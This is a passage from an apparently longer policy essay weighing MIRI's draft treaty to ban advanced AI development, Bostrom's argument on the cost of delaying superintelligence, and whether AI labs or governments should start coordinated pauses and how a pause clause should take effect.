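The draft depends on threats, and some of the states it would threaten have nuclear weapons. If Russia refused to join and built a large data centre, bombing it could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent. Supporters can reply that force would come last, and that a coalition including the United States and China could first cut off nearly all advanced chips. They can also argue that any government convinced of the danger might attack such a project without a treaty, and with less warning. These arguments work well for small states but less well for a nuclear power that doesn't believe in the danger and already has its own chips. The low limits also make mistakes more likely, because a forbidden run could be done in 100 days with only 290 chips, which are hard to tell apart from an ordinary company's computers.

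Critics also worry about concentrated power, because two governments would lead a coalition that controlled most of the world's advanced computing and decided what researchers may study. The best defence of the draft is that it also binds those two governments, which makes it more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An uncontrolled race could also leave one company or government with far more power than any inspector would have. But equality between states doesn't protect researchers in either country if their government uses the research ban to watch or silence them. Independent courts and a public list of banned topics would help in the United States, but it is hard to see who would enforce such protections in China.

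The cost of waiting may be the hardest objection. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Around 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Suppose, very generously, that it would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a year's delay would then be worth its cost only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than

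62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

If superintelligence prevented a tenth of those deaths, the figure would fall to about 0.08 points. Counting future generations as well would lower it much further. The first year or two of a pause could easily pass this test if researchers used the time well, but the tenth year might not, especially if a ban on research had also slowed work on safety. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. His argument therefore counts more against a long ban like MIRI's than against a short slowdown near a dangerous threshold.

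MIRI's team accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for its treaty. The draft is still useful as a guide to what a strict limit would require, and parts of it, such as the chip registry, would also help a milder agreement.

### Labs first or states first

Labs can begin sooner because they don't need a two-thirds majority, a summit or Trump's approval. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that a standards body would have to start without relying on the American government to lead it. Governments that join later would find tests and inspection methods that people had already tried. The chemical industry helped prepare the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way.

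Starting with states would avoid most of the trouble with competition law and bring in Meta, SpaceXAI and perhaps China from the start. It would also allow penalties that a private body can't impose. But governments may fail to agree if they try to settle everything at once, as they did with the Baruch Plan, and no government able to bind the leading American labs currently wants to slow them down. Starting with labs also carries a political risk. Mowshowitz fears that people would treat a modest federal law as having solved the problem, and politicians could likewise claim that a modest pact among labs had solved it.

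Whether labs should act before governments join depends on the obligation. Labs can start now with common tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators, since they lose little if a competitor refuses and these measures are fairly safe under competition law. A long joint pause should wait for governments, because it is legally risky and a lead of a few months is too short to sustain it. As an intermediate step, labs could draft a pause clause, seek legal clearance for it, and have it take effect only once enough other developers are covered.

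The drafters would have to decide carefully how much participation is enough for a pause to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because some of them refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states and took effect in 1997. A pause clause that required specific participants, such as Meta or China, to join would give each of them a veto. If the clause instead took effect once it covered developers with, say, 80% of the world's frontier training compute, no single small holdout could block it, though a country with more than a fifth of that compute still could.
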